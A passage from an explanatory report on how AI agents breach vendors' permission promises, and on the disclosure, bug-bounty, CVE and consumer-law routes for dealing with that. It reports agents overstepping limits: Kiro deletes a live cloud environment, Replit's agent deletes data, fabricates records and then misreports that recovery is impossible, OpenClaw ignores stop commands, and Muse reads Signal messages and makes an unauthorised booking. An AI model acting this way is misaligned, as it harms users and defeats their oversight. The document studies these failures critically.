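Aten couldn't get all of this from the Mac because, as Tsai complains, macOS gives users no way to see what an app did with Full Disk Access. Meta is better placed to provide this information. In its UK post, Meta promises "a full record of everything it has done", along with every permission the user has approved. If that record includes background syncing and the time of each approval, a user in Aten's position could settle most of the argument by publishing a few entries. A record that left out syncing would not be the full one Meta promised.

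Apple responded before anyone had settled the facts. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a 2 October notice in which Apple promised new controls that would require "very explicit user action" to grant Full Disk Access. Apple named no developer.

### A complaint that testers reproduced

Another complaint about Muse and private messages produced much better evidence. A Meta employee wrote in an internal post that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she hadn't connected to it. A colleague replied that Muse's default setup on Android gave it access to notifications.

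Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* on 18 November 2026. For the article, journalists worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to reproduce what she had seen. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, Muse got the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used the accessibility and screenshot permissions it had received during setup. On an iPhone, the requests failed.

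Meta's spokesperson replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may accurately describe Android and macOS, but Meta makes a stronger promise to British users: "Muse only works with the apps and services you choose to connect it to". A person who allows notifications has not, in any ordinary sense, chosen to connect Signal, so the promise, taken literally, doesn't describe the product that Reuters tested. It also conflicts with a later passage in the same post, where Meta explains that Muse connects Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically if the user keeps those accounts in the same Accounts Centre.

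The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show what it could access, not how often it reads messages without being asked. The evidence for unprompted reading is still the employees' posts.

The results are also relevant to Aten's case. Meta's statement that reading Messages takes two permissions may be correct for the database, but Muse could perhaps read a conversation from the screen without either. Reuters tested Signal, not Messages, so this is only a possibility, and it wouldn't explain the row number.

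Apple changed macOS that week, restricting how developers use accessibility tools and adding permissions designed for agents. Reuters judged that the update effectively blocked the method its testers had found. But the change was in a test version of macOS, and Apple said existing permissions would remain in effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*. People who set up Muse before the change may need to withdraw the old permissions themselves.

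### Kiro and Replit

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) recounts that Amazon set a target in 2025 for its engineers to use its AI coding tool, Kiro, for at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Huang argues that the engineers had authorised Kiro to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting a live environment was the right repair.

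That is a good description of overstepping, but it doesn't establish whether Kiro departed from anything Amazon had written. Huang doesn't report whether Kiro's settings required authorization before the deletion, or how much access the engineer's account had. If the settings required Kiro to ask and it didn't, the product is at fault. If the engineer had approved the action or turned off the authorization requirement, Kiro acted within its settings, and the fault lies partly with whoever gave that account the power to delete a live environment.

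An engineer's excessive access doesn't rule out a fault in the tool, because the access and the approval setting can both be at fault in the same incident. A working approval prompt wouldn't prove that the access was sensible, either.

In 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building a product with Replit's coding agent and wrote the most important limits on the agent in capital letters. On the ninth day, according to Huang's retelling of *Fortune*'s report, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 user records. It then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

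Lemkin wrote his limits in capital letters, but they were instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced them. If Replit had described a setting that blocked changes to the database, and Lemkin had turned it on, the same deletion would have shown a gap between what Replit wrote and what its product did.

Huang describes a similar failure with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A researcher at Meta told it to suggest which emails to delete and not to act until she said so. OpenClaw's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process manually.

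### From single cases to rates

A well-documented case can prove that a failure happened. It can't show how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

Muse had passed 10 million downloads by November. If 10 million users had each given it ten tasks, a failure rate of one task in a million would mean 100 broken promises, enough for weeks of headlines. A rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000, but the headlines might look much the same, because newspapers print only a few such stories. Meta calls the cases "isolated incidents", a claim about frequency that only a count from its own logs could support.

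Failures are also more likely to become public when they happen to people with an audience. Fowler, Robb and Aten all cover technology, and they try new agents early, sometimes to see what goes wrong. Robb told the Associated Press that he "went into it like a guinea pig". A user without followers would probably just complain to customer support about the same experience.

A failure also has to make a good story to attract public attention, as a stranger at the door or a $31 grocery bill for a dozen eggs does. A Gmail draft that appears without an approval prompt doesn't make a good story, although it may more clearly breach what the vendor wrote. Public attention can also improve the evidence. Meta's staff went through the logs with Robb, which they presumably can't do for every seller with a bad rating.

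The internal posts that Reuters obtained avoid some of this selection, because the employees weren't writing for the public. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen, many from a feedback group that exists to collect problems. They include a report that Muse sent an employee two bank balances that weren't his. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had leaked another user's balances or made the figures up, and the employee had no way to tell either.

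How often failures occur matters less when a vendor makes an absolute promise. Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If Muse's records confirmed such a booking under Meta's November wording, that one case would contradict "Purchases need your approval every time".

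## Reporting a gap to the vendor

Someone who finds an agent not behaving as its vendor promised can complain publicly, as Robb and Aten did, or tell the vendor first. Security researchers usually tell the vendor first through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and agree with the vendor on when to publish it. This practice suits flaws that an attacker could exploit. A missing approval prompt often isn't one, so the vendor may not accept that it needs fixing.

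### From private report to publication

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They don't require any particular disclosure policy, but they list what such policies usually contain. Combined with the AI companies' own terms, the process looks like this:

1. The researcher sends the vendor a private report with steps for reproducing the behaviour. Anthropic pays nothing for a report without them, according to the May 2026 terms of its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws.
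2. The vendor acknowledges the report. Anthropic promises to do this within three business days, and OpenAI (2025), in its policy on CVE identifiers, aims for the same.
3. The vendor tries to reproduce the behaviour and decides whether it is a flaw.
4. The vendor fixes the product or finds another way to limit the harm. The researcher keeps the details private in the meantime.
5. The two sides agree on a date and publish.
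6. The vendor credits the researcher. Anthropic does so only with the researcher's permission, and OpenAI credits those who ask, under an alias if they prefer.

These companies give a number of days only for acknowledging a report. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. OpenAI asks for silence while it works on a fix and then discusses a timeline. Meta's *Terms & conditions* require "reasonable time" to investigate and mitigate the issue. Google also makes time for a fix a condition of payment, but it writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that it doesn't try to control what researchers disclose.

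Without a deadline, a vendor that never answers can indefinitely delay publication by a researcher who follows the rules. The researcher can propose a date in the first report, though Anthropic's legal protection doesn't cover reports that come with conditions or threats. OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it may in certain circumstances share or publish the information without the vendor's consent.

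### The report of 2 July 2026

Michael and Roesner told Anthropic about the unprompted Gmail draft on Thursday 2 July. If they used the bug bounty programme, Anthropic should have acknowledged the report by 7 July, or 8 July if its staff had the Friday off for Independence Day. The researchers don't say which channel they used. They published the paper later that month. In a version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, they cite pages they opened on 7 October but still mention no reply.

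The paper came out less than a month after the report. This complied with Anthropic's terms only if the company had confirmed in writing that the paper could be published, and the paper doesn't mention this either. Publishing quickly was defensible in any case, because the finding was of very little use to an attacker and gave users a reason to check their drafts folder.

Anthropic's later changes, including the "Always ask" setting, are roughly what a researcher would hope for at step four, though the report may not have prompted them.

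### Why permission gaps fit badly

A vendor normally must reproduce a flaw before accepting a report, and some permission gaps are intermittent. An employee who tries only three times could easily see nothing wrong and close the report. Anthropic also closes false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI, and an honest report of a rare failure could look like one.

The case for secrecy is also weaker. OpenAI explains that keeping a vulnerability private can protect users until it is fixed, which makes sense when an attacker could learn the method. When an agent skips a prompt during ordinary use, no attacker is needed, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from people who could protect themselves. A Claude user who knew about the drafts could have switched the setting to "Blocked".

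Some gaps both harm ordinary users and help attackers, such as when an automated reviewer infers too much consent from a conversation and skips prompts. The researcher could then publish a short warning, such as "this setting doesn't guarantee a prompt", and keep the details private until there is a fix. Anthropic's terms would require written permission even for that warning, because it reveals that a flaw exists. The first report is a good place to ask for that permission.

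A vendor can close a gap by changing its product or its description of the product, and changing the description takes much less work. Under its terms, Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay a $100 bounty for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. Rewarding such reports is sensible because accurate text helps every later reader. But it does little for people who already chose a setting based on the old wording, unless the vendor also tells them about the change.

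### What the four companies accept

OpenAI's rules come closest to covering a permission gap that involves no attacker. In March, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk even if they aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers any potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent if the harm is plausible and material. SecurityWeek reports that the rules also cover flaws in a product's design, and that OpenAI encourages researchers to look at Codex and its connectors.

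An unwanted draft probably doesn't count as "material." An unwanted purchase is more likely to qualify, although OpenAI doesn't say whether a $31 purchase of eggs would.

OpenAI accepts reports of an agent being hijacked by text planted by a third party only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Five successes in five runs are fairly good evidence of that, because a behaviour with a true rate below 50% would produce them at most about 3% of the time. OpenAI doesn't apply the threshold to other harmful actions. If its staff did so informally, they would reject a report of a purchase prompt that failed one time in ten, which most customers would consider a serious fault.

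Anthropic limits its main bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and hallucinations. According to Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program*, its other programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but only for one that extracts answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers can email other safety concerns to the company, but it promises no reward for them.

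Two notes in Anthropic's May terms concern permissions directly. In the first, Anthropic said it was working on a broad fix for flaws in Claude Code's approval prompt for commands, and would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix covered them. Closing a report for this reason doesn't mean Anthropic considered the behaviour correct. The second note concerns the mode that accepts file edits automatically, which lets Claude Code change any file in the working folder, including files that other software may run. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this.

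Google announced a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", though Google still wants to hear about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "rogue actions" among the problems that qualify. Google uses that term for attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, so an agent that deletes its own user's files without approval doesn't obviously qualify if no one attacked it.

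Meta may pay for reports of bugs that create a security or privacy risk, with a minimum payment of $500. In an April 2026 copy of its scope page, from before Muse launched, Meta lists Meta AI's website as eligible and invites reports of privacy or security problems in its language models. Muse giving out a home address would seem to be a privacy risk. But Meta closes reports of general software bugs and missing features as invalid, and it could classify a missing approval setting as either.

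| Company | Closest match for a permission gap | Excluded | When researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | flaws in code; reports that lead to a documented security risk | model content and responses | after written confirmation |
| OpenAI | harmful agent actions, if the harm is plausible and material | jailbreaks | on a timeline agreed after a fix or mitigation |
| Google | attacks that change a victim's account or data | prompt injections, jailbreaks, alignment issues | after time for a fix |
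| Meta | bugs that create a security or privacy risk | general bugs, missing features | after "reasonable time" |

### Flaw or model behaviour?

The companies have decent reasons for keeping model behaviour out of these programmes. A bounty works best when somebody can find a defect, remove it and check that it has gone. Operator's model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, and no faulty line of code caused the other 8%. If each miss earned a reward, the company would pay repeatedly to learn a rate it had already published. Google also argues that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with what a model writes.

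Researchers can reply that the vendor's own text created the expectation. A user who selects "Needs approval" expects to be asked, and doesn't care whether ordinary code or a model failed to ask. Researchers can add that the vendor could correct the label in an afternoon, even if nobody can make a model ask every time.

The CVE Program similarly recommends against treating physical attacks on devices as vulnerabilities unless the product has a security feature, "supported claim, or policy" that defends against them. So a vendor's claim can make something count as a vulnerability when it normally wouldn't.

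I expect this reply to work well for settings and badly for general statements about how a model behaves. A label such as "Blocked" describes what the harness enforces, so an exception is a defect whichever component caused it. "Should ask for approval" is a much weaker commitment, and a vendor that has published a miss rate can fairly cite that rate.

The unprompted draft doesn't clearly fit either one. If a fixed rule in Anthropic's code exempted drafts, the main bounty should cover it as a code problem. If a reviewer model inferred consent, Anthropic could call that a model response. That reading would be strained, because the examples in the exclusion concern what a model writes to its user, while this verdict switched off a control. Without the console log, Anthropic could have treated Claude's explanation in the chat as another hallucination.

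### When a gap gets a CVE

A CVE identifier is a public reference number for one vulnerability, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same one. Organisations called CNAs assign the numbers, and many are software companies, such as OpenAI, that do this for their own products. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, so it couldn't have assigned a number itself when Michael and Roesner reported the draft.

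Under its current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, the CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as a weakness that someone can exploit, and partly as behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The second part doesn't mention an attacker. A permission setting looks much like an explicit security policy, so a gap can in principle qualify as a vulnerability.

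If a deny rule in Claude Code failed to block a matching command, that would fairly clearly be a vulnerability, because the product would have violated a policy its user wrote. An automated reviewer's failure to stop a harmful action probably isn't one, because the CVE Program recommends against counting ways around "inherently imperfect detection" unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. That recommendation may not have been written with reviewer models in mind, but it fits them well.

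CNAs should count a default setting as a vulnerability if it introduces surprising or under-documented security behaviour, and may decide not to if it is widely known and consistently well documented. Whether a default counts can therefore depend on what the vendor has written about it. Muse's default access to notifications on Android could plausibly qualify, because someone who had read Meta's promise about connected apps wouldn't expect Muse to read their Signal messages.

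Robb's "Allow Always" is a weaker candidate. The CVE Program recommends against counting well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to a product's settings as vulnerabilities. The outcome of a dispute would depend on whether Meta had documented that permission to message buyers included permission to close a sale.

It's unclear whether the unprompted draft counts as a vulnerability. A behaviour with no security impact shouldn't count, and a draft isn't sent to anyone. But the CVE Program's examples of security impact include a "violation of security policy", which is what the researchers reported. When a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the rules recommend assigning a number anyway so that people can discuss the issue.

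A vendor can't refuse a CVE identifier solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. OpenAI's policy is slightly at odds with this, since it generally reserves no identifiers for problems on OpenAI's own servers and excludes model behaviour such as policy bypasses. It also limits identifiers to exploitable, important flaws. Because Codex runs on the user's computer, a gap in it is more likely to get an identifier than the same gap in ChatGPT.

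A CVE number can help with a permission gap even when OpenAI can fix its servers without customers installing anything, because users may still need to change a setting or check what the agent has already done. OpenAI could argue that a number helps little when it can fix a flaw this way, and that is true of many flaws. The CVE Program recommends public disclosure and a number when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk, whether or not a fix exists.

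The researcher must ask the vendor first if the vendor is the CNA for the product. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

- If it is public, and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another CNA assign a number within a further 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
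- If it isn't public and the vendor decides that there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure.

A researcher who has already published therefore gets an outside decision on a fixed schedule, while one who kept quiet at the vendor's request has to start a dispute to get one. This creates an awkward incentive to publish when the vendor is likely to call the gap model behaviour.

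### Legal protection for researchers

Many companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Meta treats research that follows its terms as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and waives conflicting terms of service for that research. If someone else sues a researcher who complied, Meta will make it known that the work was authorised. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith.

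How a vendor classifies a finding affects the researcher's protection as well as the reward. Meta protects people who follow its terms "in reporting a security issue", and Anthropic presumes good faith when researchers test its systems solely to find and report potential vulnerabilities to the company. Someone who checks whether a help page is accurate, and intends to publish the answer either way, doesn't clearly fit either description. OpenAI handled this better in a 2024 version of its bounty rules. It sent reports about model behaviour to a feedback form and paid nothing for them, but extended its safe harbour to the research.

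A walkthrough probably carries little practical risk, because a tester who changes the settings on a new account and asks the agent to write an email is using the product as the vendor intended. The risk grows when other people's accounts or data are involved. Meta requires written consent from the owner of any account that a researcher interacts with, so someone testing how Muse deals with Marketplace buyers should have a consenting friend play the buyer. OpenAI also requires anyone testing MCP connections to comply with the terms of any third party involved.

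Researchers can warn other vendors about a permission gap, which is useful because products with similar settings may well share the same mistakes. Anthropic writes that it will never try to stop researchers from reporting the same kind of flaw in another company's service.

### What a good report contains

A report about a gap has to prove what the vendor promised as well as what the product did. Suppose a tester finds that the email assistant from the first section sometimes creates drafts without asking under its Ask setting. With invented details, the report might contain:

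| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Promise | "The assistant asks before it changes your mailbox or sends anything" (help page, copy saved on 3 November) |
| Product | web version 4.2, personal plan, tested 3–7 November |
| Settings | Ask; new account with no standing permissions; new session for each run |
| Requests | three ways of asking for an email to a test address, quoted in full |
| Expected result | an approval prompt before the draft appears |
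| Observed result | 34 sessions; the assistant tried to create a draft in 30 and showed no prompt in 11 |
| Evidence | tool-call logs with times; a screen recording of one run |
| Possible remedies | show the prompt every time, or state that Ask doesn't cover drafts |

The saved copy matters because vendors edit their help pages, sometimes without saying so. Dates matter for the product too, because a hosted service may have no version number that users can see. The CVE Program accepts dates to identify what was affected.

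The vendor can use the number of failures and runs to estimate how many attempts it needs to reproduce the problem. Eleven failures in 30 attempts suggest a true rate between about 20% and 55%. Even at 20%, 14 attempts would give the vendor a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, so the tester should ask for at least 14 before anyone closes the report. The tester should also include logs from the runs in which the prompt did appear, so that an engineer can compare them with logs from the failures.

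Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher needs several to demonstrate the harm. The email assistant's other gap, the unnecessary prompt before sending when the permission is set to Allow, therefore belongs in a separate message. It poses no direct security risk, so that message should probably go to customer support.

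## Legal responsibility for inaccurate descriptions

A vendor can close a bug report by classifying a missing approval prompt as model behaviour. That classification is less likely to protect the vendor under US consumer law, because liability depends mainly on what the product's description led customers to expect, regardless of which component failed.

### The three elements of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out what it has to find:

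1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

An email assistant might have a setting labelled "Asks before sending", even though an automated reviewer skips the prompt for replies it classifies as routine, about one email in fifty. The vendor might mention this only on a help page.

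The label satisfies the first element because it is an express claim that is untrue of one email in fifty. The FTC doesn't have to prove that any customer believed it, since a claim only needs to be likely to mislead.

On the second element, most people would take "Asks before sending" to cover every email, but it is less clear what counts as sending. Suppose the assistant also creates calendar events, and the calendar emails an invitation to each guest without a prompt. The vendor might reply that the setting covers only messages from the mailbox. That reading is reasonable, but so is the user's reading that it covers invitations too, and the FTC holds a seller liable when a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false. This applies even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take the false meaning. If the product is for a particular group, the FTC considers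 how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim, so a vendor can expect more technical knowledge from programmers than from people who want help with their inbox.

The third element, materiality, is rarely hard to prove for a setting label, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. Help pages can also be material, even if customers read them only after buying the product. The FTC's example is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. A help page that persuades someone to connect their inbox seems comparable.

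An omission is harder to challenge than a false statement. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive when the missing fact is needed to keep a statement or a reasonable expectation from being misleading. A help page isn't deceptive merely because it never mentions drafts, but it probably is if the vendor promises there that the user "approves every change" and doesn't disclose that drafts are exempt.

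A vendor can also face legal action over a claim it never checked. The FTC considers an objective advertising claim deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it, because making such a claim implies having one. A vendor that wrote "Asks before sending" without measuring how often the prompt appears would have difficulty defending the claim, even if nobody had yet found a failure.

### Intent and fine print

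Deception doesn't require intent, so a vendor can have deceived its customers even if its staff believed the label was accurate. Knowledge does make the case easier to prove, because the FTC presumes that a false claim is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false. A researcher's private report could therefore be important evidence, since a vendor that had received one would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to doubt its own text.

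The FTC warns that a disclaimer or other accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, since a reasonable person may read only the headline. In a case against the supermarket chain Giant Food, the FTC agreed that few if any readers would read the fine print. But in another case it accepted that the body of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the body to enter the advertised contest.

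By that reasoning, an exception counts for much more if the user has to read it to make the choice. The imaginary vendor's help page probably wouldn't make up for its inaccurate label, but changing the label to "Asks before sending, except routine replies" probably would. Customers might then dispute what "routine" means.

### Facebook's "Only Friends"

The closest precedents concern privacy settings at Facebook and Google. None involved an AI agent, so they apply to approval prompts only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because in each case users relied on a setting whose effect was allegedly overstated in the company's text.

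According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2012), Facebook told users that they could "control who can see" their profile by choosing an audience such as "Only Friends". Any app that one of those friends used could still get information from the profile, including photos, marital status and place of work. Users could block this with a setting on another page, but Facebook said that page was about "applications you use", so someone who used no apps had no reason to open it.

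Another charge concerned a December 2009 redesign in which Facebook promised "more control" while making some information public and overriding choices that users had already made. About 586,000 people who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile lost that protection for details such as their name, picture and list of friends. The FTC called this deceptive because Facebook hadn't adequately disclosed it, and unfair because Facebook applied the change without informed consent to information it had already collected. A vendor that redefines "Needs approval" for people who have already selected it could face a similar charge if it doesn't tell them clearly.

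Facebook had also told users that an app would get only the information "it requires to work". The FTC alleged that a quiz about a television show could get a user's relationship status and links to all their photos. Vendors make the same kind of promise when they write that a connector uses only the data a task needs.

Facebook settled, and the resulting order became final in August 2012. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) quotes the order's main terms. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far users could control the privacy of their information, or what steps they had to take to do so. It also required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess the programme every two years.

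The same complaint alleges that Facebook broke the order. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that "the people you share with can always share your information with others, including apps". It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect, although the sharing continued. In 2014 it announced that developers would no longer get data about a user's friends, but it privately let more than two dozen developers keep that access after the cut-off, some until June 2018.

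One allegation depends on Facebook's April 2018 statement that it would use facial recognition "if it is turned on". The phrase implied that users had to opt in, but tens of millions of them had to opt out.

The FTC (2019) announced that Facebook, now Meta, would pay a $5 billion penalty to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order. That order covers "any product or service" and lists home addresses among the information it protects. If the version now in force has the same scope, it also applies to what Meta writes about Muse.

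### Google's Safari help page

Google's 2012 case was about a help page where it told users of Apple's Safari browser that they didn't need to opt out of its advertising cookie, because Safari's default setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing". The FTC (2012) charged that Google nevertheless placed the cookie on their computers for several months, in many cases by using an exception in Safari's default blocking. Google paid $22.5 million and had to disable the cookies, but admitted no violation.

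The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from October 2011 over its social network Buzz. In general, the FTC can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can seek penalties when a company breaches an order. Meta and Google therefore have more to lose from an inaccurate sentence than an agent vendor with no such order. Such a vendor would probably get an order first and face penalties only if it breached that order.

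Google's settlement with the FTC took months, but private users can't sue under the FTC Act. Some Safari users sued Google under other laws in February 2012. More than fourteen years later, on 27 August 2026, a judge refused to let their case proceed as a class action, according to Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that represents Google.

### Two settings for one kind of data

State attorneys general can obtain money without an earlier order. In 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 of them $391.5 million over a setting called Location History. Kristen Hilton, a lawyer for Oregon, told OPB (2022) that Google had assured users that with the setting off, "the places you go are no longer stored". That was untrue, because another setting, Web & App Activity, collected much the same data. The Tennessee Attorney General's *40 Attorneys General Announce Historic Google Settlement over Location Tracking*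 (2022) explains that Location History was off by default, while Web & App Activity was on.

A careful user could therefore have checked the setting with "location" in its name, found it off and still been tracked. Agent permissions can create the same problem, because a user who blocks one tool may not realise that the agent can get the same information through another.

Google admitted no wrongdoing, according to Courthouse News. The remedy largely concerned what Google tells users. Privacy Laws & Business' *Google agrees to pay $391.5 million settlement in the US* says Google must show users more information whenever they turn a location setting on or off, and must make key facts about tracking impossible to miss. Oregon's investigation began with a 2018 Associated Press article, so journalists who test a setting can start a case of this size.

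### Rodriguez v. Google

Few such disputes reach a jury, but *Rodriguez v. Google* did. It concerned a supplementary part of the same Web & App Activity setting. People who turned it off expected Google to stop saving what they did in other companies' apps, but Google kept collecting the data in anonymised form.

Google argued that users had consented. It had told them they could control what was saved "in your Google Account", and it kept the anonymised data outside the account. When users turned the setting off, an "Are You Sure?" window also linked to information about the data Google would still collect. The jury rejected this defence. The foreperson said, "The average user is probably a skimmer," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* (2025).

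On 3 September 2025 the jury awarded $425.7 million against Google. The case covered about 98 million devices, so the award came to roughly $4 per device by Fortune's (2025) calculation. The jury cleared Google under a California computer-access law, and MLex reports that the jury didn't find the "malice, oppression or fraud" required for punitive damages. Google was therefore liable without a finding of bad motives, though such a finding could have increased the amount it had to pay.

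The plaintiffs won on two privacy claims, not on a deception claim, but Google's description was still central to the case. Judge Richard Seeborg wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) that collecting the data was "not problematic in isolation". The violation came from Google's misrepresentations about it. The evidence included a survey Google had commissioned, in which participants expected the switch to stop their activity from being saved, and an email in which an employee called the wording "very deceptive".

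The plaintiffs also asked for an injunction and $2.36 billion of Google's profits, but Seeborg refused both. By then Google had rewritten the page to state that, regardless of these settings, it "can collect and use data that is not associated with your account". Seeborg found that this fixed the main problem. The old wording had left users to work out that "control what is saved in your account" gave them no control over data saved elsewhere.

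Vendors can take some comfort that changing a few sentences spared Google an injunction, but the change did not reduce the damages for the years when the old text was up. Seeborg denied Google's motion for judgment and the plaintiffs' motion for a new trial in August 2026, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). Google filed a notice of appeal in September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

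When an agent reads a user's messages after the user has switched off that access, its conduct looks a lot like Google's in *Rodriguez*. The case is a weaker fit for an agent that buys groceries without asking, because the user has lost money rather than privacy. A state consumer-protection law would be a more natural basis for that claim.

A class action about an agent could also be harder to run. Seeborg let the class against Google stand because Google's text and the practice it misdescribed were the same for everyone. If an agent skips one permission prompt in fifty, some users will never have had a prompt skipped, and others may have granted a standing permission. The plaintiffs could still argue that everyone read the same false label, but they would have more trouble showing that it harmed everyone.

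### The EU's rules

The EU's nearest counterpart to the FTC's rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans claims that deceive the average consumer about a product's main characteristics and are likely to change what that consumer buys or how they use the product. More recent laws add duties for particular kinds of product.

The AI Act has the most detailed rules about documentation, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that describe the human oversight measures. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. A provider that relied on approval prompts for this could breach both articles if the prompts didn't appear as described. Article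 14 also addresses people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That is a concern for any provider whose oversight consists of prompts that tired users approve without reading.

Most agents that handle email or write code aren't high-risk. The category covers AI in certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The vendor's text helps determine whether a product's use is on that list, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and sales materials. A vendor that advertises a general agent for sorting CVs may take on duties it would otherwise avoid.

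The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone who intends to rely on Articles 13 and 14 should therefore check the current consolidated text.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software more broadly, though not every purely hosted service. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The duty to report vulnerabilities applies only when a malicious actor is exploiting one, so a prompt that fails during ordinary use doesn't trigger it. The duty to report incidents might apply if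 a "Blocked" setting failed and exposed sensitive data. Most of the Act's other duties, including those on the information manufacturers must give users, start on 11 December 2027.

The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the older rules, at least until the vendor substantially modifies it.

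Under the Directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account how the manufacturer presents the product, including its labelling and instructions for use. A promise to ask before deleting anything therefore raises the level of safety a user can expect. A warning doesn't lower that level to the same extent, because a recital in the Directive states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

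The Directive's main limit is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses them privately. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves.

| What the agent does despite its description | Can the user claim under the Directive? |
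|---|---|
| deletes a family's photo collection | yes, for the lost data |
| deletes a company's customer database | no, because the data is professional |
| buys $31 of groceries | no, because the loss is purely financial |
| gives a stranger the user's home address | not for the disclosure itself, but possibly for an injury that results |

The user would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though the Directive lets courts presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the Directive doesn't cover the loss, the user would have to rely on contract, consumer or data-protection law.

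### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that directly address false statements by AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The largest developers also must not misstate whether they follow their own published safety framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

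Under SB 53, "catastrophic" means a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading human control. A false "Asks before sending" label falls outside the law, regardless of how many customers it misleads, because an agent that sends emails without asking falls far short of this definition.

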